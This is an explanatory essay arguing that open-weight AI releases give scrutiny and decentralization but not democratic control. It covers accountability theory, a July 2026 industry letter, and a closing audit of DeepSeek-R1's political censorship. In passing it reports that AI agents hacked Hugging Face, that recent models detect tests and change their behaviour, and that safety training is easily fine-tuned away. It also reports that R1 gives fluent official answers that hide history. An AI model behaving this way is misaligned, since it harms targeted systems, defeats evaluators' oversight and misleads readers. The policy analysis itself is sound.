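# Why releasing open weights does not amount to public oversight of AI

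## What open weights are, and three things people expect from them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They and the model's architecture, the fixed layout of its calculations, determine how it turns an input into an output. Well-known open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. Developers keep closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, on machines they control, and outsiders can use them only through a chat window or a programming interface.

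Developers that release weights often say that they are democratizing AI. People may expect any of three things from this: that outsiders can examine the model, that many parties can change it and run it themselves, or that the public gains a say in how it behaves. Being able to download the weights does much to make the first two possible, but it doesn't give the public a say, which depends on laws and institutions.

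### What a release contains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most of the calculation is multiplying numbers that represent the text by the model's weights. A large model has billions of weights. At the start of training they are random and the output is gibberish. Training code then runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result is a file of numbers. Nobody can read a fact or a policy directly from it, but anyone with the file, the architecture and suitable hardware can run the model.

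The law review article *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) compares a model's architecture to a building's blueprint and its weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the rooms. A typical open-weight release includes the architecture, the weights, the code for running the model, a license and some documentation, but usually not the training data or the training code.

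Open-weight models also differ in what their licenses allow. DeepSeek's license for R1 permits commercial use and any modification. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to seek a separate agreement, and another policy lists forbidden uses.

Open-source AI is a narrower term than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It names four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer has to provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system". A developer that cannot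 share some of the data can instead give a full account of its origin, selection and processing. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open-source offices in companies and governments, list Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the models that fail the definition and OLMo among those that meet it.

By September 2026 scores of businesses had come out in support of open weights, and the distinction between open weights and open source was getting lost. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) accepts the businesses' points about access and competition, but argues that weights alone allow only some of the four freedoms of open source, and those only partly. A person with the weights can run the model at home, choose who hosts it and train it further on private data, but cannot fully study it because the material used to train it is missing.

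The Initiative's example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 published the full training dataset and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive stages of training, so researchers could add new information to the training data and observe how the model memorized or forgot it. With only the finished weights, they would have had no record of the earlier stages.

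Weights help investigators answer some questions but not others. Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car hitting a Black woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators could check whether the training data included enough night scenes and enough people in wheelchairs. With the weights, experts could test whether the system gives some pedestrians lower priority than others. But even if the manufacturer had published every weight, investigators would still need the car's logs to find out whether it detected her at all, mistook her for a shadow, or braked too late.

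### From the weights to the answer a user reads

When a company uses a downloaded model to answer its customers' questions, several steps come between the model file and the customer, and each can change the model's behavior.

The company may first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples and so changing its weights. It may then quantize the result, storing each weight at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on far cheaper hardware. The rounding also changes the output, often slightly, but the company won't know by how much without testing.

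The company's software then places a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, ahead of every customer's message. It may add other text, such as the earlier conversation or documents from the company's database. If the company has connected tools, the model's output can trigger a web search or run a program, and the software adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Filters may stop a message before it reaches the model, or a reply before it reaches the customer. The interface determines what the customer sees, including any buttons and warnings.

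The whole chain fits in one line. Write W for the published weights, Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes and Q for the rounding. Let s be the system prompt, r the added documents and tool results, u the user's message, f the model's calculation and g the filters and interface. Then:

answer = g( f( s, r, u ; Q(W + Δ) ) )

The download supplies W and the code for f, and the user supplies u. The deployer, meaning whoever runs the model as a service or builds it into a product, chooses everything else. An outsider who tests the published weights is testing one special case, with no fine-tuning, rounding, system prompt or filters. This is useful because faults in W often remain in the deployed system, but the system customers use is different from the one tested.

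System prompts alone can substantially change a model's output. Nobel and colleagues blame them for the historically false pictures, including some of multiracial Nazis, that an early version of Google's Gemini produced. Some companies publish their prompts, while others keep them secret. The application layer, which is the software around the model, matters as much, so two products with identical weights can behave very differently.

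Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components. Listing who controls each one shows how little of the system people get when they download the weights.

| Component | What it covers | Who controls it | In a typical open-weight release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, data centers, electricity | Chip designers and makers such as Nvidia and TSMC, cloud companies, power utilities | No |
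| Data | Material for training and fine-tuning | Publishers, platforms and data firms that own it; the developer that selects it | Rarely |
| Source code | Code for training and for running the model | The developer | Code for running it, usually; training code, often not |
| Model weights | The learned numbers | The developer until release, then anyone with a copy, within the license | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | The deployer | No |
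| Operational controls and records | Filters, logs, documentation | The deployer for filters and logs, the developer for documentation | Some documentation |
| Application layer | Interface, memory, tools | The deployer, or the owner of the platform it builds on | No |
| Human layer | Researchers, engineers, people who rate outputs | Employers and contractors, within labor and immigration rules | No |

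The parts list includes a human layer because developers tune their models on the judgments of hired annotators, who rate millions of outputs and have no say in the design. These annotators are often low-paid contractors in countries such as Kenya, India or the Philippines.

The deployer and the user can be the same person, which the table understates. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer writes the system prompt, picks the filters and keeps the logs. No closed model offers that much independence, and it is a real gain for people with the skill and hardware to use it.

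### Scrutiny, decentralization and democratic control

People expect three things from open weights. *Scrutiny* means that outsiders can examine a system and publish what they find. *Decentralization* means that many independent parties have the power to modify and run a system. *Democratic control* means that a body answerable to the affected public can set and enforce binding rules for a system. *Public oversight* combines scrutiny with democratic control, so that an accountable body can get information, demand reasons and compel a change.

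An invented example shows how easily a town can have scrutiny without the other two. The town's only clinic uses a downloaded model to sort patients' messages into those that need an answer today and those that can wait. The license permits testing but forbids modification. A statistician at a nearby college downloads the same weights, tests them on made-up messages and finds that the model rates chest pain as less urgent when the writer is a woman. She publishes the result. The clinic belongs to a chain with headquarters elsewhere, and the chain thanks her but changes nothing. The town council has no power over the chain's software.

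If the developer relaxes the license, power over the model can be decentralized without the other things people expect from open weights. Suppose the clinic, the pharmacy and the school nurse each fine-tune a version, run it on their own machines, and keep the modified weights and logs private. A patient who dislikes the pharmacy's version can try the clinic's. But the statistician can test only the original, which nobody in town still uses, and no rule binds all three.

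Or suppose the clinic stops using the downloaded model and rents a closed one from a company that allows no outside tests. The elected council passes an ordinance requiring a nurse to read every message about chest pain within the hour. The ordinance also lets an inspector examine the clinic's records in confidence and fine it for breaches. The clinic complies. The town then has democratic control without the other two, because the residents' representatives have changed what happens to patients even though no outsider has examined the model and a single company runs it.

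The same story contains the best argument for open weights. The council knew to worry about chest pain because somebody had been free to test the model and publish the result. If the model had been closed from the start, the council might never have asked. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls this transparency a governance mechanism in its own right, and cites scholarship that finds flaws surface sooner and evaluations gain credibility when a wide community can check them. It adds that the benefit is "not automatic", because someone must have the skill and coordination to act on what the testers find. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which would tie each release to evidence about its risks, also pairs openness with spending on institutions that can govern it.

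*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes open weights as the first requirement for a model that a community governs together, and says the community must also govern the data, computing power, documentation and energy behind it. Open weights do seem necessary for a commons of that kind, but they may not be for public oversight in general, since the council's ordinance worked on a closed model. How much oversight needs openness depends on whether a public body can compel access to the information in other ways. A body with no inspectors and no legal right of access may have only the published weights to go on.

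### Four meanings of democratization

The confusion has a lot to do with the word "democratising". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that AI companies used it to mean four different things.

Democratizing *use* means making AI easy for many people to use. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, spoke of empowering billions of people to make art. A free closed chatbot can serve this aim as well as an open model can.

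Democratizing *development* means letting more people help design and build AI. Releasing weights is one way to do this; others are access to computing power, education, and project management. More than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that worked in 46 languages. The company Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French government funded it.

Democratizing *profits* means spreading the money that AI earns, for instance through taxes. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, firms would bind themselves to donate part of their profits if those profits ever reached a substantial share of the world's economic output, such as 1 percent.

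Democratizing *governance* means spreading influence over the decisions themselves: whether, how and by whom AI should be built, used and shared.

"Democratizing" the use, development or profits of AI means little more than widening access. More people get to use AI, build it or profit from it, but that doesn't determine who decides how wide access should be. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it directly, and someone could use it to find new poisons. A public that understood this might choose to license a handful of laboratories and make the resulting medicines available to everyone who needs them. That choice would restrict use and development but would still be entirely democratic. Seger and colleagues therefore argue that governance takes precedence, because access is good when the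 people it affects would choose it, and a democratic process is the way to find out whether they would.

Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, warned against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world" and offered open models as the remedy. He did not address who should decide to release such models, or how. In practice his own company, which was also unelected, made that decision.

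A defender of open weights can reasonably ask which public should oversee them, since weights cross every border within hours of release and a legislature's authority ends at its own. Seger and colleagues list the available routes to democratic decisions and the weaknesses of each. Existing laws and standards bodies reach only as far as democratic societies do, and they are prone to delay. Bodies that bring together companies, academics and civil society have so far produced only non-binding agreements. Open consultations hear only from people who choose to take part. Seger and colleagues see more promise in panels like citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot to mirror the population and briefed with the help of experts. Such panels could in principle be global, but they would govern only if someone were required to follow their decisions.

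A defender of open weights could also argue that if no body can legitimately decide for everyone, it is better to spread the power among thousands of users than to leave it with five companies. That may well be right, but a defender who argues this is treating decentralization as a second best and conceding that collective decisions are missing.

### A test for accountability

To tell real power over a system from a mere view of it, one needs a definition of accountability. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, supplied one while studying the European Union. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the forum being whoever the actor has to answer to: a parliament, a court, an auditor, sometimes a journalist. It has three stages:

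1. **Information.** The actor must inform the forum about its conduct.
2. **Debate.** The forum can question the actor, both about the information and about whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. **Consequences.** The forum can pass judgment, and the actor may suffer for it or, for that matter, benefit.

Scholars disagree about whether the last stage is essential. Some think reporting and justifying are enough. Bovens insists on the last stage because the mere possibility of a sanction distinguishes an actor who is answerable from one who is volunteering information. He defines sanctions broadly, including fines, vetoes, forced resignations and ruined reputations. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a fault and parliament presses for the remedy.

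By this standard, transparency is necessary for accountability but not enough for it, because publishing information does not bring the actor before any particular forum. Consultation is not enough either, because it collects opinions before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

The statistician in the invented town has information and can write to the clinic's owners, but they don't have to reply. If the evening news reports her findings, the chain's reputation may suffer, which Bovens would count as an informal consequence. Scrutiny alone can achieve that much, which is sometimes a lot. The council, with its inspector and its fines, has all three stages.

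A company that hosts other people's models can demand an explanation from an uploader and delete the upload. This covers the three stages of accountability (information, debate and consequences), but no citizen chose the company for the job. Bovens addresses this when he considers how good an accountability arrangement is, rather than whether one exists. In a democracy, he writes, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to officials and agencies, and each is accountable to whoever delegated the power. From this democratic perspective, an arrangement is good to the degree that bodies with a democratic mandate can monitor conduct and get it changed. We should therefore ask who authorized the overseer, as well as whether the three stages are present.

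Bovens was writing about public officials, so applying his test to private AI developers stretches it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied it to six ways of governing AI and treated legitimacy as a separate question. Rost rated the United States Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices with machine learning "strong" on accountability. The regime provides several forms of oversight that don't depend on anyone publishing weights: manufacturers must submit evidence before they sell a device, the agency keeps a database of harmful events, advisory committees and Congress can ask for reasons, and the agency can order a recall or withdraw its authorization.

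Rost gave a rating of "strained" to COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Trade secrecy blocks information about the tool, so disclosure would help. Rost expects disclosure to help less with the most capable models, because recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behavior. An overseer who holds every weight and training log may therefore still misjudge them. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgments, but the medical regime is still a working example of a public body that compels others to give it information.

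### A facade and a fragmentation

Nobel and colleagues credit openness with letting teams in Nairobi or São Paulo adapt advanced models to local farming and public health, and with letting journalists and independent auditors check what companies and governments claim. They also describe two ways it can work against democracy.

Releasing open weights can make concentrated power look publicly controlled. The weights are free, but running a model for millions of people takes cloud computing that a few corporations own. If those corporations also own the apps in which most people use AI, they decide which uses to allow there, whatever a skilled minority does with the downloaded weights. Nobel and colleagues call such firms de facto private regulators, able to decide which political speech or scientific research to allow on their platforms. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*,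 Widder and colleagues argued in 2024 that many systems labeled open are closed in practice, and that a few firms can keep their hold on the industry however much they release.

Anybody who dislikes a platform's rules can take the weights and leave, which limits what the platform can impose on its users. Leaving helps the person who leaves, but it doesn't change the rules for people who lack the hardware or know-how to do the same, including nearly all of a clinic's patients.

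Openness can also spread control among so many people that no collective rule can be enforced. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot recall them or reliably enforce its own terms, and legal compliance becomes harder to secure. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that use restrictions are often missing from the modified versions people upload. Limiting who first receives the weights may not prevent this loss of control. Meta at first gave the weights of its original LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved case by case, but Seger and colleagues record that a copy was circulating on a public file-sharing network a week later.

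Releasing open weights divides both control and blame among many parties. One party trains a model, another fine-tunes it, and a third hosts the result for a fourth to build into a product. Bovens calls the same difficulty within governments "the problem of many hands", in which an outsider cannot work out who contributed what to an outcome or whom to hold to account. Governments have a partial remedy, because a forum can hold the whole organization or its minister liable. No single organization or official is answerable for a thousand modified copies of a model. Nobel and colleagues add that this suits the original developer, which can distance itself from what others do with its product. Individual users gain power while society becomes less able to set rules.

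People disagree about how much that loss matters. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* cites work that finds only limited evidence that open weights add much risk in the most cited kinds of misuse. If a model does little harm, people have little reason to miss the power to regulate it. The loss becomes a problem when the public wants a rule but has no one to direct it to.

The facade and the fragmentation can both affect a single model, when a few companies control the version most people use and nobody controls the rest. The remedies then conflict. Reducing the concentration would mean spreading hosting, computing power and apps among many more providers, but to enforce a rule, the public would want a small number of identifiable parties that a regulator can reach, most likely the same large hosts and platforms.

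## The July 2026 industry letter for open weights

In July 2026, some of the largest hosts and platforms, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, made a joint case for open weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, prompted the letter. Moonshot unveiled the model in mid-July and said it rivaled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The release rattled investors, and policymakers in Washington began to talk about cracking down on Chinese AI, as Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

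On July 24, a week after Kimi K3 appeared, 25 companies and organizations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared it in his first post on X. The other signers that day included IBM, Palantir, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI, Google and Amazon soon signed. By August 3, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signers, including Uber, Comcast and Spotify. The list includes no labor union, consumer group or city government.

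Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". According to Willison, Amodei worried that authoritarian governments would build models stronger than America's and that people would use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

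Commercial interest explains some of this line-up, though it doesn't make any company's position wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they can run, while Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed.

The signers asked Washington to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also asked policymakers not to treat distillation in general as theft, and to use narrower legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying from closed models. Public money for evaluation would help scrutiny, but the signers did not propose any public body that could examine a model, question its developer or order a change.

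### Five claims

The signers argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one themselves or paying top prices for every task. This claim about decentralization is largely true. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. It also describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's license keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, and this restriction gives those communities a say. Putting the recordings online for anyone to use would have widened access, but the communities would have lost their control.

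The claim about competition also concerns decentralization, in this case of market power. The signers expect open weights to create rivalry among developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and application makers, and so keep the gains of AI from being concentrated in a few hands. Open models are close enough to closed ones to compete with them. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that they lagged by about four months. But competition rewards companies for giving buyers what they want, which isn't always what the public wants. For example, more competition among makers of software for rejecting insurance claims would help insurers reject claims faster and at lower cost.

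The group that the letter says will gain control narrows as the letter goes on. Near the start, open models are a way of "giving Americans greater control over the technology they rely on". Three paragraphs later, customers gain control, and by the end of that paragraph the customers are organizations, which can keep hold of their data, adapt models to their needs and run them wherever their business requires. These are real benefits for an organization. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep patients' records in the building, and no supplier can raise the price or swap the model overnight. But "Americans" must include the hospital's patients, and the letter offers them nothing further, so power passes only from the developer to the deployer.

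The signers write that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can scrutinize an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They point to open-source software as proof that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting on the debate, some experts make the same comparison with Linux, an operating system whose flaws a large community finds and patches. The comparison works better for finding flaws than for patching them. Programmers can usually trace a flaw in Linux to specific lines of code and correct it in a regular update, but testers can rarely trace a model's fault to particular weights, and a corrected release does not fix the copies that companies have already fine-tuned and deployed.

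The testers are also missing information about training data. Mozilla, one of the letter's first signers, checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

The letter's safety argument is mainly about cyber defense. The signers argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that depending on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". A case from the same month supports their argument. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, and when Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with closed models, its questions triggered the models' security filters, so it used an open model instead.

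There is also evidence on the other side. In late September Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic screens the questions people ask its own models and can close accounts, but nobody can do either for a downloaded model. *Media Monitor* adds that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests, and that a recent preprint found no protection that withstands every kind of tampering. Lambert (2026), whose newsletter Interconnects AI had signed the letter, reopened the question in October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a burst of critical software flaws came to light. He described cyber risks from AI as starting to materialize, though he also thought the strain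 on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working.

Resolving this dispute over how much harm open models cause and how much they prevent would not settle who decides how much harm is acceptable. Many experts favor staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety builds up, but somebody would have to judge that evidence. The signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but they don't say who would judge whether a harm had been demonstrated.

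The signers concede that a developer cannot control weights once it has released them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that prohibition is the wrong response and that defenders need strong models too. That may be a good reason not to ban open weights, but it doesn't help anyone find a modified version. Regulators still face Bovens's problem of many hands and don't know whom to summon. The problem is smaller with deployers, since a hospital, for example, knows which model it runs. A law could require the hospital to keep a record, but the signers did not ask for such a law.

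### When the government is the danger

The letter is mostly about customers. Gladstein (2026) makes a better political case for open weights in the *Journal of Democracy* essay *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, starting from people who have reason to fear their own government. Gladstein imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who needs AI to plan a protest by morning. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions pass through a company's servers, where the company can read them, a government can ask for them, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. If she runs a downloaded model on her own machine, no company has a record to hand over. She also doesn't need a credit card from a trusted bank, which closed services generally require and billions of people lack.

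Nobody can cancel her access later, either. The feature of GLM-5.3 that alarms Anthropic is the one that protects her.

Alex Gladstein is chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which trains activists to use AI. In a year it has worked with dozens of advocates, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia, Roya Mahboob of Afghanistan and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. Activists have made online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down, all by telling an AI agent what they wanted. Most of these people have far more ideas than staff, so an assistant that can write software or edit a video helps them a lot.

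Current tools do not yet fully support this argument. Gladstein concedes that running AI locally is still at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents activists want. HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 8* recommends open models partly because people can reach them through encrypted services, such as Maple, that keep no conversation logs. That is a sensible compromise, but it requires users to trust a provider again. HRF has also asked what a dissident risks by relying on a model, such as Z.ai's, from a company that operates under an authoritarian regime.

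Other advocates make the argument without invoking a police state. Elizabeth Seger, first author of the 2023 paper on the four meanings of democratization, is now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. According to *Media Monitor*, she thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) goes further and calls concentrated power the greatest risk. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), a post for the digital rights group Access Now, presents projects in which openness can increase people's agency over AI and describes openness as a path to long-term independence.

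### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways a dissatisfied person can respond to an organization. One is "exit", which means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member resigns. The other is "voice", which means trying to change the organization from within by complaining, organizing or voting. Open weights make exit much easier. A dissident can switch from ChatGPT to a model on her laptop, and a hospital can leave a supplier it dislikes. Democratic control is a form of voice that includes the power to enforce decisions.

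Customers can sometimes change what a provider does by leaving. They have to notice a fault, care about it, have a comparable alternative and be able to afford the switch, and the provider has to lose something when they go. Open weights supply the alternative and often make it cheap. This seems to work on price. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that open models limit what closed developers can charge even without winning much of the market. The threat of customers leaving is presumably enough to hold prices down.

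But many customers who could leave don't. According to MIT Sloan, open models achieve about 90 percent of closed models' performance at release, close the gap quickly, and cost 87 percent less to run. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue calculated that moving work to open models wherever it made sense would save the world economy about $25 billion a year. Nagle thinks organizations don't switch because they default to what is popular. Customers who won't switch to save that much money probably won't switch over a fault that mainly harms other people.

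Customers put pressure on a company when it loses sales if they leave. Suppose a company rents hiring software to 10,000 employers at $600 a year each, and the software ranks older applicants too low. Correcting the fault would cost $240,000 a year. If more than 400 employers would leave over it, the company would save money by correcting it. If the developer gives the model away instead, all 10,000 employers can leave without reducing its sales. Meta is in a similar position. In October 2026 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, and Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from the model. Meta may still care about its reputation, but users put little pressure on a developer when they stop using a free model.

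The applicants never bought the software, so they have nothing to cancel, and most will never learn which model ranked them. However many of them object, the company loses no money unless a newspaper, a court or an employer takes up their complaint. An applicant can avoid the software only by giving up the chance at the job.

Easy exit can even leave such people worse off. If the company corrects its ranking, employers who liked the old one can switch to a downloaded model and tune it to rank applicants as before. Exit makes providers answer to those who can leave, in this case the employers.

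Hirschman had noticed a related problem with Nigeria's railways, which kept performing badly despite competition from trucks. He concluded that the trucks were part of the reason, because the customers who would have complained loudest switched to them. The railway could fall back on public money, so losing their business had little effect on it. Open weights could have the same effect on AI services. Hospitals with the engineers to run their own model are also the best able to press a supplier for changes. Once they leave, the supplier hears mainly from small clinics with no technical staff.

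Gladstein's dissident has a good answer to much of this. Voice is useful only where somebody has to listen. In Iran, a state agency with the power to inspect models and demand logs would be another danger to her, and exit is worth more than any oversight her government could offer. She gives up no democratic control by leaving, because she had none. The point also applies outside dictatorships, because an elected government can want a protester's messages too, and Gladstein's list includes India, where governments win and lose elections.

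The same reply complicates democratic decisions elsewhere. If Congress restricted open weights, even after a completely fair debate, some of the harm would fall on people in Tehran, to whom Congress is not accountable. Anyone who wants democratic control over the release of powerful models has to address this problem. It is probably the best reason for such control to focus on how people deploy models within a country, where those affected can at least vote.

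Exit cannot change the state she is hiding from. Her private model doesn't remove any surveillance cameras, and the interior ministry can download the same weights. Gladstein writes that authoritarian governments, above all China's, are using AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale. Exit and voice can help each other, however. In a later essay on East Germany, Hirschman described how the flight of thousands of citizens to the West in 1989 helped set off mass protests by people who intended to stay. A tool that lets people organize safely may likewise make voice possible where it had been too dangerous. That would be a large benefit, though the change would come from the protests.

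The dissident also depends on a few companies for her next model. In November 2026, after Huang had resigned from Nvidia, the Financial Times reported that his departure could weaken the whole supply of open models, according to Slashdot's summary, *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Under Huang, Nvidia had released its own models and bought Hugging Face. Gladstein reports that industry insiders shared the fear, and that Huang has since returned. The dissident has no say in who runs Nvidia, and if the supply had weakened, the copy on her laptop would have kept working but fallen further behind the models her government can buy.

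### Scott's criticism of both camps

*Pacing the Frontier*, a very different letter, appeared four days after the open-weights letter. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace it deliberately.

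Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, an opinion piece for the news site Truthout, argues that the two letters are compatible, even though one group of signers wants fewer restrictions and the other wants a way to slow down. The open-weights letter concerns the spread of AI, and its signers want to make customizable models easier to build into every part of the economy and public life. The other letter concerns the most advanced models. Scott expects the few companies that build them to become indispensable to any government that tries to manage those models, and to help define the dangers and write the rules. He foresees two tiers, with AI in use everywhere at the bottom and a small, protected group at the top.

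OpenAI's conduct fits this reading. The company signed the open-weights letter while its chief scientist signed the other, so at least one leading developer saw no conflict between them. The open-weights letter's signers promise control to whoever deploys a model, but Scott is also right that they ask for no public power over the deployers.

His argument is weaker when he treats the two letters alike. The employees did ask for a government effort, and governments can answer to voters. The prediction that companies would dominate that effort is plausible, because officials usually need the companies' expertise, but legislators could guard against this by hiring their own experts and giving them a right of access.

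Scott's focus on corporate power also leaves little room for Gladstein's dissident, who benefits from the open-weights camp even if every signer acted out of self-interest. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, finds opportunism on all sides and thinks that participants sometimes keep the debate shallow on purpose. His complaint is a useful check on Scott's because an argument can be right even if a company profits from it.

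In August the White House drew up a framework for voluntary review of advanced models before their release. People familiar with the plan told CNN that it covered only the most powerful closed models, as Gold reported in *Open vs. closed*. Open models were exempt, at least initially. Officials would therefore get an early look at Claude and ChatGPT but not at open models, which developers cannot recall after release.

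## DeepSeek-R1: researchers found the political refusals, companies rewrote them

Outsiders can still study open models after release, and they have examined DeepSeek-R1 unusually closely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before giving a final answer. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's leading reasoning models at a much lower cost. Users soon noticed that it wouldn't discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and that it answered questions about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position.

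These reports did not establish whether the restriction was in R1's weights or in DeepSeek's serving software. Chinese rules require companies that offer AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and DeepSeek might have complied by putting a filter on its website. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restriction in a company's serving software affects only that company's service, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of the model. A newspaper in Berlin that ran R1 on its own machines would escape a filter on DeepSeek's servers but not a refusal that DeepSeek had trained into the model.

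### Locating the refusals

Because the weights were public, researchers could run R1 without DeepSeek's own software, and it still refused political questions. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied these refusals at scale in *R1dacted*. They needed questions that R1 would not answer properly but an ordinary model would. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts about topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party was little help, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent of them. Many of the prompts asked for something dangerous and were political only in that they were set in China.

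So the researchers built their own collection in four steps:

1. They gathered 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that China Digital Times, an independent news organization, had preserved. From these they drew up 96 categories of sensitive people, events and subjects.
2. They had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions on these categories, and searched two public collections of Twitter and Reddit posts, each with about 85 million entries, for questions that people had asked.
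3. They ran the questions past three reference models, o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and dropped any question that at least one of them flagged as unsafe.
4. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept those that it censored.

This left about 10,030 questions in English, roughly 90 percent of them from Reddit and Twitter. R1 gave a stock official answer to 97.3 percent of them. When the researchers asked about the history behind Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. It refused the other 2.7 percent outright. R1 skipped its usual reasoning for both kinds of response.

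The stock answers are probably a more serious problem than the refusals. Readers can look elsewhere after a refusal, but they may not realize that a fluent paragraph of official history leaves anything out. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship.

The 10,030 questions don't measure how often R1 censors, because the researchers kept only questions that it had censored. To measure this more fairly, they had another model write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the categories. Its lowest rate was two thirds, for the Great Leap Forward. The rate also varied by language. When the researchers translated the original questions, R1 censored almost all of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. When they asked it to summarize or translate the deleted articles, they saw no censorship. DeepSeek's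 training seems to have tied the censorship to direct questions more than to the subjects themselves.

When the researchers ran their own copy of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, but it was much stricter on its official website. Most of QwQ's restrictions were therefore in the web service, whereas many of R1's were in the weights. Someone who could use only the two websites would have seen both chatbots evade questions, with no way to tell that the restrictions were in different places.

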